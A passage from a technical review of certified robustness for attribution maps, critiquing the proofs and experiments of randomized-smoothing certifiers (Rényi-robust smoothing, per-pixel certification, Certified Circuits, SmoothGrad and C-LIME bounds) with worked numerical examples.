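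The Laplace formula in the paper contains misprints. It gives a positive divergence even when the perturbation is zero. For noise of standard deviation σ and a perturbation of ℓ1 size ρ, the standard formula is

1/(α − 1) · ln[ α/(2α − 1) · e^((α−1)√2ρ/σ) + (α − 1)/(2α − 1) · e^(−α√2ρ/σ) ]

### A product where there should be a sum

The next step is to connect the divergence between noisy images to a difference between averaged maps. Liu and colleagues define Rényi robustness for this, which limits the divergence between the maps at x and x + δ. But their definition multiplies the terms P_i^α / Q_i^(α−1) over all pixels instead of adding them.

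That version cannot measure a change in ranking, because the product stays the same when the second map has the same scores in a different order. For a map with vote shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and α = 2, the printed formula gives −4.0 nats both when the map is unchanged and when the top two pixels trade places. With a sum, the divergence is 0 in the first case and 0.37 nats in the second. The paper's appendix uses a sum to calculate how much divergence a change in the top k requires, so the product looks like a mistake. However, the proof that links privacy to Rényi robustness relies on the product and needs to be replaced.

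The votes are non-negative and add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. If we take one noisy copy of the image, draw a rank at random with probability equal to its vote, and report the pixel that holds that rank, then the probability of reporting pixel i, over both the noise and the draw, is exactly its averaged vote m_i. The smoothed map is therefore a probability distribution over pixels, and the procedure that samples from it uses only the noisy copy, not the clean image.

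Processing two distributions in the same way cannot increase the divergence between them. The divergence between the smoothed maps at x and x + δ is therefore at most the divergence between the two noisy images. This bound holds for any base map and any order α, as long as the tie-breaking rule does not depend on the clean image.

### The divergence needed to displace top features

The certifier now needs to know how different two maps must be before the top k can lose k₀ of its members. Let S contain the k₀ lowest features in the top k and the k₀ highest features outside it. (The paper describes this set correctly in words, but the range of ranks it prints has two members too many.) Liu and colleagues suppose that the cheapest way to displace k₀ features is to give everything in S the same score and rescale the map to add up to 1. This leads to

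M = ( (1/2k₀) · Σ_S m_i^(1−α) )^(1/(1−α))

D_needed = −ln( 2k₀M + Σ_(not S) m_i )

M is a kind of average of the scores in S, and it approaches the geometric mean as α approaches 1. With Gaussian noise, fewer than k₀ features can leave the top k as long as αρ²/(2σ²) is smaller than D_needed. The certified radius is σ√(2D_needed/α), and the certifier can choose the α that makes it largest.

For the earlier shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with k = 1 and α close to 1, M is √(0.6 × 0.3) = 0.424. The closest map that ties the first two pixels has shares of about 0.447, 0.447 and 0.105, and D_needed is 0.053 nats, which gives a radius of 0.325σ. The best order, near 1.5, raises the radius only to about 0.33σ.

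The formula is correct when k₀ is 1, but it can certify too large a radius when more than one feature is displaced, because a feature that enters the top k and already scores above the common score does not have to be lowered to it. For example, with shares of 0.50, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.01 and α = 2, the printed formula certifies that no perturbation within 1.39σ can push both of the top two features out of the top two.

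Moving the input by 1.3σ can push both of the top two features out of the top two. Suppose that each noisy copy gives its whole vote to one feature, and that the copies are sorted by how far they lie in the direction of the attack. The fourth feature gets the votes of the furthest 1%, the third gets those of the next 24%, and the first two split the rest. Moving the input by 1.3σ in that direction raises the fourth feature's share to 0.15 and the third's to 0.58. That leaves 0.27 for the first two, and if their copies are divided suitably, each gets about 0.13, which is less than the share of either the third or the fourth.

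The repair is easy to program. After computing M, it removes from S any newcomer that already scores above M and any displaced feature that already scores below M. It counts the removed features as unchanged, recomputes M, replaces 2k₀ with the number of features still in S, and repeats until no more features are removed. In the example, this removes the third feature and lowers the radius to 1.12σ. The Gaussian rule gives 1.16σ for the same guarantee.

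### When each rule gives the larger radius

For k = 1 and Gaussian noise, the Rényi method cannot certify a larger input change than the Gaussian rule if both start from the same vote shares. Suppose the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A base map can have one pixel that ranks first on all noisy copies on the near side of a flat boundary, and a second pixel that ranks first on all copies beyond another, parallel boundary. The two pixels' vote shares tie when the input has moved by 0.39σ. The Gaussian rule certifies changes up to this distance, and no valid proof that uses only the shares can certify larger ones.

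The Rényi method does better when many features must be displaced and each has a tiny share. Imagine 2,000 features and k = 1,000. The first thousand have a share of 0.0008 each and the others 0.0002. If each noisy copy gives its whole vote to its top pixel, the two methods certify the following radii:

| Guarantee | Rényi method | Gaussian rule |
|---|---|---|
| At least half of the top 1,000 remain | 0.46σ | 0.19σ |
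| All of the top 1,000 remain | 0.02σ | 0.19σ |

The Gaussian rule compares one pair of features at a time, and in this example every pair has the same gap. The Rényi method accounts for all the displaced features together, so displacing 501 requires far more divergence than displacing one.

However, the same shares can also arise when each copy divides its vote equally among its top 1,000 pixels. No pixel can then receive more than 0.001 from a single copy, so multiplying all the scores by 1,000 keeps them between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking. The averages become 0.8 and 0.2, and the Gaussian rule now certifies the entire top 1,000 up to 0.84σ. The Rényi radii stay the same because the shares have not changed.

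So the Rényi method is most promising when the votes go to only a few pixels per copy and a partial overlap is enough. Both rules can use the same estimated averages with the same error margins, so a certifier can compute both radii and take the larger without lowering the confidence level.

### Why the ℓ∞ guarantee fails

For ℓ∞, Liu and colleagues calculate the divergence between generalized normal noise and a shifted copy of it. Their result is correct for one coordinate, but they use it as the divergence for the whole image. When the noise is independent across coordinates, the divergence for the whole image is the sum of the divergences for each coordinate.

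This causes no problem for the smaller norms. With Gaussian noise, summing over the coordinates gives the squared ℓ2 norm, which the formula already contains. With Laplace noise and a fixed ℓ1 budget, the attacker maximizes the divergence by using the entire budget on one coordinate. Under an ℓ∞ budget, however, the attacker can move every coordinate by the full amount at once.

None of the papers cited here sums the contributions of all the coordinates. Liu and colleagues use noise with standard deviation 0.1 and shape parameter 10, and attacks of size about 0.03. With these values, each coordinate contributes 0.167 nats in their formula, so the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 image contribute about 25,000 nats in total. Their bound for the whole image is 2.7, including the factor of e for converting between norms.

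With the voting curve used in the experiments, the largest vote for an image of this size is at most e^15 times the smallest. Any two smoothed maps therefore differ by at most about 15 nats, far less than 25,000, so this argument cannot guarantee any overlap at 0.03. Even if displacing the top features required the full 15 nats, the certified ℓ∞ radius would be only 0.0008, a fifth of one intensity level.

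A better proof could not rescue the claim, because a simple base map provides a counterexample. Suppose the map ranks pixel A first when the average brightness of the noisy image is below a threshold, and pixel B first otherwise, and only the top pixel in each noisy copy gets a vote. Averaging over 150,528 values shrinks the noise in the brightness to a standard deviation of 0.00026. If the threshold is 0.001 above the brightness of the clean image, A wins in all but about 5 in 100,000 copies. The formulas of Liu and colleagues then require 4.2 nats to put B level with A, more than the 2.7 they allow for the attack, so they certify A's lead at a radius of 0.03. Yet raising every value by 0.002, half an intensity level, gives B nearly all the votes.

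Real networks may be much less sensitive to a uniform change in brightness. But the certificate is supposed to hold for any base map, and it uses no information about the network that would rule this one out.

General limits on smoothed classifiers also apply to a map in which only the top pixel gets a vote, because such a map is a smoothed classifier whose classes are the pixels. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) prove that for a broad class of noise distributions with independent coordinates, the largest certifiable ℓp radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) when p > 2, where d is the number of input values. For ℓ∞ the rate is 1/√d, the same loss as converting an ℓ2 certificate to ℓ∞. They also show that no noise shape in the generalized normal family improves on Gaussian noise by more than a constant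 factor.

Noise with shape 10 is worse than Gaussian noise for this purpose. For a small shift r in one coordinate, the divergence is about 1.59(r/σ)² with shape 10 and 0.5(r/σ)² with Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation. Over a large image, where each coordinate can shift only slightly, the Gaussian radius is about 1.8 times as large.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) drops the restriction to independent coordinates. It examines how much noise a distribution needs to protect every base classifier within a given ℓp radius, again for p > 2. For ℓ∞, the standard deviation must grow in proportion to the radius times √d in 99% of the pixels. With a radius of 0.03 and 150,528 values, that product is 11.6, while pixel values range from 0 to 1. The bound also depends on a constant and the gap between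 the top two scores, so 11.6 indicates only the order of magnitude. The paper concludes that the noise eventually overwhelms the image.

A similar-looking limit for ℓ2 is less damaging. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a result by Wu and colleagues that, for noise symmetric about the origin, the certified ℓ2 radius is less than 5/√d times the radius of a ball containing a certain share of the noise. That share depends on the leading class's votes. For Gaussian noise, the ball's radius is itself roughly σ√d, so the limit is about 5σ and does not shrink as the image grows.

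These objections concern the proof in the 2021 preprint. Liu and colleagues published a journal version, *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Renyi Differential Privacy*, in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2022, and its abstract still claims the guarantee for ℓ∞. No correction seems to have appeared. Relying on the claim would require a proof that sums the divergence over all coordinates, and the brightness example suggests that no such proof exists at the published radii.

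### The experiments on VOC2007

For their own method, Liu and colleagues report the overlap that their formulas guarantee alongside the overlap that remained after an ℓ∞ attack:

| ℓ∞ size of the attack | Claimed guarantee | Observed overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.672 | 0.674 |
| 0.03 | 0.508 | 0.656 |
| 0.04 | 0.271 | 0.628 |

The left-hand figure in the first row is not a valid lower limit, although it differs from the attack's result by only 0.002. At a size of 0.02, the divergence over a 224 × 224 image is already about 10,000 nats, so a corrected calculation would guarantee nothing in any of the three rows.

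The right-hand figures come from a weak test, because the attacker never tried to change the smoothed map itself. In the main comparison, Liu and colleagues built each attack against the top 2,500 pixels of the plain gradient map and then ran the smoothed methods on the perturbed image. They state that they used the same setting in the experiments with different attack sizes. An attack aimed at the smoothed map could well have lowered the overlap further.

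The same reservations apply to their test of different noise levels. As the standard deviation rose from 0.07 to 0.3, the observed overlap rose from 0.535 to 0.748, and the claimed guarantee rose from 0.169 to 0.729. More noise probably makes the maps more stable, but the rise in the claimed guarantee is not evidence of this.

The sampling correction would be a problem even with a correct formula, because it is about 0.39 times the largest vote with the 50 copies used here. Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the sampling error but give no confidence level for the guarantees in their tables.

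As an empirical defence, the method still has something to recommend it. Under the transferred attack, its overlap was about 10% better than that of Sparsified SmoothGrad, and the advantage was greatest when computation was scarce:

| Noisy copies | Rényi-Robust-Smooth | Sparsified SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.8% | 22.1% |
| 15 | 60.8% | 47.7% |
| 30 | 65.7% | 57.0% |

Ties probably explain much of the difference at five copies, since averaging five votes of 0 or 1 can produce only six different values, and graded votes separate the tied pixels. Liu and colleagues also found that the highest-ranked pixels in their maps fell inside the labelled object more often than those in Sparsified SmoothGrad's maps, even after they gave the older method a better rule for breaking ties.

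## Certifying each pixel separately

A guaranteed overlap gives the number of top-ranked pixels that will stay at the top, but not which ones. Suppose a certificate for a 224 × 224 photograph of a retina guarantees that 80% of the top fifth of pixels will stay there under any permitted perturbation. About 2,000 of the 10,000 highlighted pixels may then drop out. They could be scattered around the edge of the highlighted area or make up an entire small lesion.

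Anani and colleagues instead certify each pixel separately, using a method from image segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel to a class such as "road" or "car". In *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) showed how to certify a segmentation network. The same method applies to attribution maps because sparsification turns a map into a segmentation with two classes.

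### From scores to three labels

The certifier first chooses K (the percentage of pixels that count as important), the noise level σ, a threshold τ of at least one half, the number of noisy copies n and the tolerated probability of failure α. The procedure is then:

1. Add fresh Gaussian noise to n copies of the image and compute the base map of each.
2. In each map, give the top K% of pixels a 1 and the rest a 0.
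3. For each pixel, count how many copies gave it a 1 and how many gave it a 0.
4. Test whether the more common value would occur in more than a share τ of all possible noisy copies.
5. If the test succeeds, label the pixel "important" or "unimportant" accordingly. If it fails, abstain.

The method works with any attribution method, because it uses only the finished maps. (Anani and colleagues print a range of 50 to 100 for K, but their experiments use values from 5 to 50.)

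Abstaining on unstable pixels lets a certifier still give guarantees for the others. Fischer and colleagues considered two simpler schemes, one that treats the entire segmentation as a single label and one that certifies every pixel and reports the smallest radius. Under either scheme, one unstable pixel can leave the user with no guarantee. In one setting on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, their certifier with abstention abstained on 7% of the pixels and classified 84% correctly, against 87% for the same network without certification.

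### What the radius guarantees

The radius follows from the Gaussian bound on a single averaged score. If a pixel's class has a share above τ at x, its share at x + δ is above Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) − ‖δ‖/σ). This is at least one half as long as

‖δ‖ ≤ R = σΦ⁻¹(τ)

With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R = 0.15 × 0.674 ≈ 0.10. Every certified pixel gets this same radius, even if its share is far above the threshold.

Fischer and colleagues make the stronger claim that a certified pixel's label is the same at x + δ, but their proof shows only that its class keeps a majority there. A pixel that is important in 76% of the noisy copies of x might be important in only 51% of the noisy copies of x + δ, and the certifier would then abstain. Only a share above Φ(2Φ⁻¹(τ)) at x, or 91% in this setting, rules out such an abstention. A certified label can therefore become an abstention within the radius, but not the opposite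 label.

Changing a pixel from certified important to certified unimportant takes a perturbation of at least 2R, or 0.20, because the pixel's share must fall from above 75% to below 25%. If an alteration is smaller than 0.20, and two people certify the original and altered images independently, each at 99.9% confidence, then with probability at least 99.8% no pixel will be important in one map and unimportant in the other.

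Anani and colleagues describe an important pixel as one that robustly stays in the top K%, but the guarantee for the averaged map is weaker. At x + δ, the pixel is in the top K% of more than half of the noisy copies. Fewer than 2K% of the pixels can meet that condition, by the same counting argument that Levine and colleagues use to certify ranks. A pixel labelled important at K = 10% is therefore guaranteed only to stay in the top 20% of the averaged map.

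### Testing 50,176 pixels at once

The certifier uses each pixel's count to calculate a p-value, the probability of a count at least that high if the true share were exactly τ. A p-value below α = 0.001 would be enough to certify a single pixel, but applying that rule to all 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image could produce about 50 false certificates.

The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, so each pixel needs a p-value of at most 0.001/50,176, or 2.0 × 10⁻⁸. With τ = 0.75 and 100 copies, a pixel must keep its class in at least 96 copies to meet this threshold, although the theorem requires only a true share above 75%. A count of 96 has a p-value of 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ for a count of 95.

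This gap causes many unnecessary abstentions. A pixel with a true share of 90% easily meets the theorem's condition, but it has only a 2.4% chance of keeping its class in at least 96 of 100 copies. With 1,000 copies, it would need to keep its class in only about 82% of them and would almost always pass.

The Holm correction is slightly more lenient. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with α/N, the second with α/(N − 1), and so on, until one fails. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) calls it strictly better than Bonferroni. Both corrections keep the probability of any false certificate in the map below α, even though all the pixels share the same noisy images.

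Anani and colleagues say they use the sampling procedure of Fischer and colleagues, which applies Holm by default, but their own earlier segmentation paper, *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024), uses Bonferroni. The choice makes little difference with 100 copies, because under Holm a pixel with a count of 95 passes only after about 83% of the pixels have passed with 96 or more. In Fischer and colleagues' segmentation experiments, switching from Holm to Bonferroni usually raised the share of abstentions by less than half a percentage point, and by 1.7 points at most.

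The number of copies also limits how high the threshold can be set. At τ = 0.95, even a pixel that keeps its class in all 100 copies has a p-value of 0.006, which is too high to certify it. Anani and colleagues found that every attribution method fell to 0% certified at this threshold and concluded that it needs more copies. By the Bonferroni calculation, it needs at least 346, and 100 copies cannot certify any pixel at a threshold above about 0.84. Fischer and colleagues saw a similar drop on Cityscapes with 300 copies once τ exceeded 0.92. The same calculation for their two million pixels puts the limit at 0.93.

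Fischer and colleagues guess each pixel's class from a separate, smaller set of noisy copies before they test it, because choosing and testing the class on the same data could bias the result. With only two classes and a threshold of 0.75, an implementation could safely skip this step. A class would pass wrongly only if the other class had a true share of at least 25% but occurred in at most 4 of 100 copies, and the chance of this is already within the error that the test allows.

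A user who can accept a few false certificates may relax the test. Fischer and colleagues describe a version that limits the probability of k or more errors. On simulated data with a million components, allowing even one error greatly reduced the number of abstentions. Relaxing the test would help less here, because allowing about 1% of the pixels to be wrong lowers the required count only from 96 to 93 in the simplest version of the test.

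*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) uses conformal inference, which calibrates a prediction on sampled data, and leaves far fewer pixels undecided on Cityscapes than the smoothing certifiers do. However, its guarantee concerns perturbations drawn from a distribution rather than every perturbation in the ball.

The 99.9% confidence applies to one map at one value of K. Anani and colleagues often overlay the maps for K = 50%, 25%, 10% and 5% to show a hierarchy of importance. If each map has a 0.1% chance of containing an error, the overlay has up to a 0.4% chance of containing one.

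### Which attribution methods give stable pixels

Anani and colleagues applied the procedure to 12 attribution methods and five ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-50-2, ResNet-152, VGG-11 and ViT-B/16. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and the other four are convolutional networks. They used 100 validation images, chosen at random from those that ResNet-18 and VGG-11 classified with high confidence. Results might be worse on images classified with less confidence.

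The methods fall into three families:

- Backpropagation methods pass a signal from the output back to the pixels. They include the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, Input × Gradient and Guided Backpropagation, which keeps only positive gradients. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) instead divides the output score among the units of each layer in turn.
- Activation methods combine the network's internal feature maps into one coarse heatmap. The study includes CAM and four variants of it, among them Grad-CAM.
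- Perturbation methods hide parts of the image and record how the output changes. Occlusion slides a patch across the image, while RISE applies thousands of random masks and averages the results.

Each method produced maps at two places in the network, the input and the final layer that still has a spatial layout. The final-layer maps have far fewer values, and Anani and colleagues enlarged them to the size of the image by interpolation. They plot the certified shares as bar charts without printing the values, so the results for ResNet-18 are best read as a ranking:

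| Methods | Input layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | highest share certified | high |
| LRP | second highest | higher than at the input |
| Gradient, Guided Backpropagation | close to zero | highest, with nearly constant maps |
| Integrated Gradients, Input × Gradient | close to zero | below the activation methods |
| CAM and its variants | poor | high, above all Grad-CAM++ and Layer-CAM |
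| Occlusion | well below RISE | much improved |

The methods ranked similarly at the input layer on the other convolutional networks. RISE also did well on the transformer. The gradient methods did badly there at both layers, and the activation methods did worse than on the convolutional networks. Anani and colleagues did not test LRP or CAM on the transformer because neither can be easily extended to it.

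They say the gradient methods fail because they rely on the size of the input. This may be true of Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient, which multiply by the input, but the plain gradient doesn't multiply by it. A more likely cause for all four is that gradients change abruptly from one noisy copy to the next, so few pixels reach 96 out of 100. A larger sample might certify many more.

RISE has two advantages in this test. Its base map is an average over 6,000 random masks, which removes much of the variation before the certifier adds any noise. The masks also start as a 6 × 6 grid, so the map is coarse and neighbouring pixels tend to rise and fall together. Coarseness probably helps the final-layer maps in the same way. A user who needs fine detail may therefore prefer LRP, which marked the eye of a fish at K = 5% and the whole fish at K = 50%.

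The experiments also covered radii of 0.17 and 0.22, which at τ = 0.75 require noise levels of about 0.25 and 0.33. Most methods certified fewer pixels as the noise increased. RISE still certified the most pixels at the input layer at every noise level.

### How the share of certified pixels can mislead

Anani and colleagues measure robustness by the share of pixels on which the certifier does not abstain. This measure gives important and unimportant pixels equal weight, and when K is small, nearly all pixels are unimportant.

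An attribution method can score well even if its maps are pure noise. Suppose it gives every pixel a new random score in each noisy copy. At K = 5%, each pixel falls outside the top 5% in about 95% of the copies. With 100 copies, about 44% of the pixels would then reach a count of 96 and be labeled "unimportant". With 1,000 copies, practically all of them would, and the method would score close to 100% without identifying any important pixels. This can happen whenever K is below 25%, because the expected share of zeros is then above the threshold of 0.75. At K = 30% or 50%, a random map would certify almost nothing, so those settings allow a fairer comparison.

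A map that ignores the image altogether would be perfectly stable, so constant maps are a problem at any K. The final-layer maps of the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation had the highest certified shares on the convolutional networks, but they were nearly constant, grid-like patterns that revealed little about the image. Anani and colleagues attribute the patterns to max-pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small region.

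These maps also show a problem with ties. In one set of examples at K = 50%, Anani and colleagues report that every pixel was certified as unimportant. This is impossible under their printed definition, which gives a 1 to exactly half of the pixels in each copy, so at most two thirds can receive a 0 in more than 75% of the copies. The software presumably gives a 0 to pixels tied at the cutoff, so the rule for ties can determine the label of every pixel in a map.

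The bar charts show the important and unimportant pixels in different shades. Reporting a separate number for each group would make the results easier to interpret, especially alongside the numbers for a random map at the same K and n.

### Tests of location and deletion

Stable pixels can still be in the wrong place, so Anani and colleagues added a localization test, Certified GridPG. They joined four images from different classes into a 2 × 2 grid, asked for the attribution map of one class, and measured how many of the certified important pixels fell inside the matching image:

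score = important pixels in the matching image / important pixels in the whole grid

Chance alone would give 25%. They made 100 grids for each method.

The constant maps did poorly on the test. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation fell to about chance at the final layer. RISE, LRP and Occlusion scored almost perfectly at the input layer when K was 10%, as did CAM and Grad-CAM at the final layer. The activation methods did worse than chance at the input layer.

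A weakness of the score is that it doesn't account for how many pixels the certifier labelled. The plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients got some of the best input-layer scores on Wide ResNet-50-2 and ResNet-152, even though the certifier labelled almost none of their pixels. If the only pixel certified as important lies in the correct image, the score is 100%, and if no pixel is certified as important, the formula divides zero by zero.

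Large values of K also limit the score a stable map can reach. If a map at K = 50% is perfectly stable, half of the grid is certified as important, but the matching image fills only a quarter of the grid, so the score cannot exceed 50%. At K = 30%, which Anani and colleagues used to compare robustness with localization, the limit is 83%. Some of the improvement in localization at smaller K comes from this higher limit, although they suggest that it comes from focusing on fewer pixels.

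They also describe the certified share and the localization score as fixed within the certified radius. This does not follow from the theorem, because a perturbation within that radius can turn important pixels into abstentions and abstentions into important pixels, which could change both values.

Anani and colleagues used a deletion test on ResNet-18 to check whether the network relies on the pixels certified as important. They set these pixels to zero, starting with those certified at the lowest K, and recorded the network's confidence in the correct class after each step. At the input layer, confidence dropped most after the first step with LRP and RISE, and least with Grad-CAM. At the final layer, the prediction changed after a single step with most methods.

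The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation also caused steep drops at the final layer, even though their maps located nothing. Anani and colleagues suspect that deleting a grid of pixels leaves an artificial pattern that disrupts the network's output. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) adds a deletion test called ROAD to the standard one. ROAD fills the gaps with plausible values to reduce such artefacts. Repeating the experiment with ROAD would show how much of the drop comes from setting pixels to zero. The number of pixels removed at each step also differs between methods, because it depends on how many the certifier labelled important. Removing only a few pixels will have little effect on the network, even if they are well chosen.

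Taken together, the three tests favour RISE and LRP at the input layer. The evidence for LRP is limited to convolutional networks.

### The same labels for parts of a network

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) extends the three labels from pixels to a model's neurons or connections. It certifies which of these components belong to a circuit, a small part of a network that carries out a particular task. Researchers find a circuit by running the network on a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles, and a few changes to that set can produce a different circuit. The certifier therefore deletes examples at random, instead of adding noise to pixels, and labels each component "in", "out" or "abstain" according to how often it appears in the resulting circuits.

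The certified radius is now the number of examples that someone may add, remove or replace. If the certifier deletes each example with probability p, the radius is ln(1.5 − τ)/ln p, rounded down. A guarantee against five changes at τ = 0.75 requires p to be at least 0.944, so each run would keep about 6 of every 100 examples. Even with τ close to 1, p must be at least 0.87.

In experiments on image and language models, the certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than uncertified ones and had up to 80% fewer components. The claim that a circuit stays exactly the same within the radius has the same flaw as the claim for pixels. The formula ensures only that a component's label keeps a majority, so a component certified as "in" could become an abstention.

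## Bounding the distance and angle between two maps

The certificates described so far mostly concern ranks. A user who cares about the size of the scores needs a limit on how much the whole map can change. Here a map's length is the ℓ2 norm of its scores, and the distance between two maps is the length of their difference.

The distance bound for a smoothed map has a short proof, but it requires an upper bound G on the length of every base map. Most of the difficulties below come from finding G or from converting the distance bound into an angle bound.

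### How far a smoothed map can move

Let g(z) be the base map at z and let m(x) be its average over Gaussian noise around x. Where the two clouds of noisy copies, around x and x + δ, overlap, they contribute equally to both averages, so that part cancels out. The share of each cloud left over is

t = 2Φ(‖δ‖/2σ) − 1

The shift m(x + δ) − m(x) is therefore the difference between two vectors, one from each leftover part, and neither is longer than Gt. In the worst case they point in opposite directions, so the shift is at most 2Gt. The normal density never exceeds 1/√(2π), which makes t at most ‖δ‖/(σ√(2π)). This gives

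‖m(x + δ) − m(x)‖ ≤ G√(2/π)‖δ‖/σ ≈ 0.80 G‖δ‖/σ

With G = 1, σ = 0.2 and a perturbation of size 0.03, the smoothed map can move by at most 0.12.

If the scores are never negative, the angle between the two leftover vectors is at most 90°, and the limit falls to √2Gt, or 0.085 in the example. The toy model from the first section reaches the √2Gt limit. Its two clouds differ by t = 0.056, and its smoothed map moves by √2 × 0.056 = 0.08.

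### From distance to angle

A shift of 0.12 should be compared with the length of the smoothed map. If a gradient map's scores sum to 1, so that G = 1, and 150,528 features share the attribution equally, the map's length is 1/√150,528, or about 0.0026. The permitted shift is then about 46 times the map's length, so the certificate allows the shifted map to point in any direction.

Let a be the limit on the shift. Every possible perturbed map lies in a ball of radius a around m(x). If the ball does not reach the zero vector, the largest angle occurs where a line from zero just touches the ball. The sine of that angle is a/‖m(x)‖, so

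cosine ≥ √(1 − a²/‖m(x)‖²)

If a is at least ‖m(x)‖, the ball contains the zero vector and the bound guarantees nothing about direction. With a = 0.12:

| Length of the smoothed map | Largest angle | Lowest cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.7° | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 13.9° | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 36.9° | 0.80 |
| 0.12 or less | no limit | no guarantee |

Scaling every base map to length 1 before averaging is a simple way to make G = 1 valid for any network. The squared length of the smoothed map then equals the average cosine between the maps of two independent noisy copies. If that average is 0.25, the smoothed map has length 0.5. The certificate is therefore stronger when the maps of the noisy copies point in similar directions. The drawback of scaling is that a copy with a tiny gradient counts as much as one with a huge gradient.

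When G = 1, solving for the perturbation gives a certified radius of 1.25σ‖m(x)‖√(1 − T²) for a required cosine T. With σ = 0.2 and a smoothed map of length 0.5, the cosine is guaranteed to stay at or above 0.9 for perturbations up to size 0.055.

The certifier also has to allow for a finite sample. By McDiarmid's inequality, the average over q noisy copies lies within

c = G(1 + √(2 ln(1/β)))/√q

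of the exact smoothed map, except with probability β. Unlike the margin for top-k overlap, c does not grow with the number of features. At 95% confidence and G = 1, it is 0.49 with 50 copies and 0.038 with 8,192. The certifier adds c to a and uses the length of the sampled map. In the example with length 0.5, this lowers the guaranteed cosine from 0.97 to 0.95.

A distance bound also guarantees that some rankings won't change. One feature will stay ranked above another if its attribution is larger by more than √2a, which is 0.17 here. In a map of length 1 or less with thousands of features, few pairs will differ by that much.

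### SmoothGrad and C-LIME

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves a bound of this kind for the original SmoothGrad, which uses signed gradients and no sparsification. In this bound, G is instead the maximum length of the network's gradient over all inputs.

They also cover C-LIME, their variant of the popular method LIME for continuous features. C-LIME needs no gradients. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, records the model's outputs, and fits a linear model to them by least squares. The fitted weights are the attributions. With unlimited copies, SmoothGrad and C-LIME give the same map, in which feature i has the score

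covariance of feature i and the output, over the noisy copies, divided by σ²

so a certificate for one is a certificate for the other.

The printed results need two corrections. Agarwal and colleagues give the smoothed map a Lipschitz constant of G/(2σ), which is too small. For example, the one-feature model f(x) = |x| has gradient −1 below zero and 1 above. With σ = 0.2, moving the input from 0 to 0.03 changes the SmoothGrad score from 0 to 0.12, but the printed constant would limit the change to 0.075. The proof loses a factor of 2 because it equates the total absolute difference between two densities with their total variation distance, which is half as large. Restoring the factor gives G/σ, and the direct calculation above improves this to 0.80G/σ. The |x| example shows that no smaller constant holds for every model.

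The theorem's claim that the two maps are equal for any function also needs correcting, because the equality fails when the output jumps. A decision tree has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so SmoothGrad gives every feature a score of zero, but C-LIME's regression still gives a nonzero slope near a jump. The equality holds for ordinary neural networks, whose outputs are continuous.

Proving a value of G for a deep network is hard. There is a way around it when the output is a probability. The C-LIME map is the gradient of the model's average output under the noise. The second derivative of that average, in any direction, is the mean of the output times (z² − 1)/σ², where z is a standard normal variable. It is largest when the output is 1 for |z| > 1 and 0 otherwise, which gives 0.48/σ². Hence

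‖m(x + δ) − m(x)‖ ≤ 0.48‖δ‖/σ²

for any model with outputs between 0 and 1, including a decision tree if the map comes from C-LIME. With σ = 0.2 and a perturbation of 0.03, the limit is 0.36, while the map itself can be as long as 0.40/σ = 2.0. This bound beats the one based on the gradient whenever G exceeds 0.61/σ, or about 3 in this setting.

*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) also finds that the possible change in a smoothed gradient map shrinks in proportion to 1/σ, but its theorem covers only one-layer networks and gives no constant.

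Agarwal and colleagues give formulas for how many copies each method needs, but the formulas contain an unspecified constant, so a certifier cannot get a number from them. The number of copies grows slightly faster than the number of features for C-LIME, but depends on the number of features only through a logarithm for SmoothGrad. In their experiments, on small networks with at most 15 input features, the two methods produced nearly the same map after about 100 copies. They tested stability by comparing each input's map with those of ten random neighbours. The distance between these maps fell towards zero as the number of copies grew, and SmoothGrad levelled off at about 200 copies. Random neighbours are a much weaker test than an attack, and much of the improvement must come from smaller sampling errors.

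### Uniform noise and overlapping balls

Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, replace Gaussian noise with noise drawn uniformly from an ℓ2 ball of radius r. Their 2023 bound could not handle large images because it needs the network's second derivatives, and they wanted a method that could.

The two clouds are now solid balls with centres at x and x + δ. The argument is the same as before. The overlapping region contributes equally to both averages, so the shift is at most 2Gt, where t is the share of each ball that lies outside the other. (Wang and Kong write M for G.) In n dimensions this share is

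t = 1 − I_s((n + 1)/2, 1/2), with s = 1 − ‖δ‖²/4r²

where I is the regularized incomplete beta function, which standard statistical software provides. If the perturbation is at least 2r long, the balls do not overlap and t = 1.

Even at a radius of 3.5, uniform noise changes each coordinate very little in high dimensions because it is spread over so many. Its standard deviation per coordinate is r/√(n + 2), and t is almost the same as for Gaussian noise of that standard deviation. Uniform noise therefore has no real advantage over Gaussian noise with the same amount of noise per pixel.

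It also follows that no direction is certifiable beyond a fairly small perturbation. A smoothed map is never longer than G, so the shift limit 2Gt must be below G, which requires t < 0.5. This holds only up to about 1.35 standard deviations, even if all noisy copies have exactly the same map:

| Dataset | Input values | Noise per value at r = 3.5 | Largest perturbation with any guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
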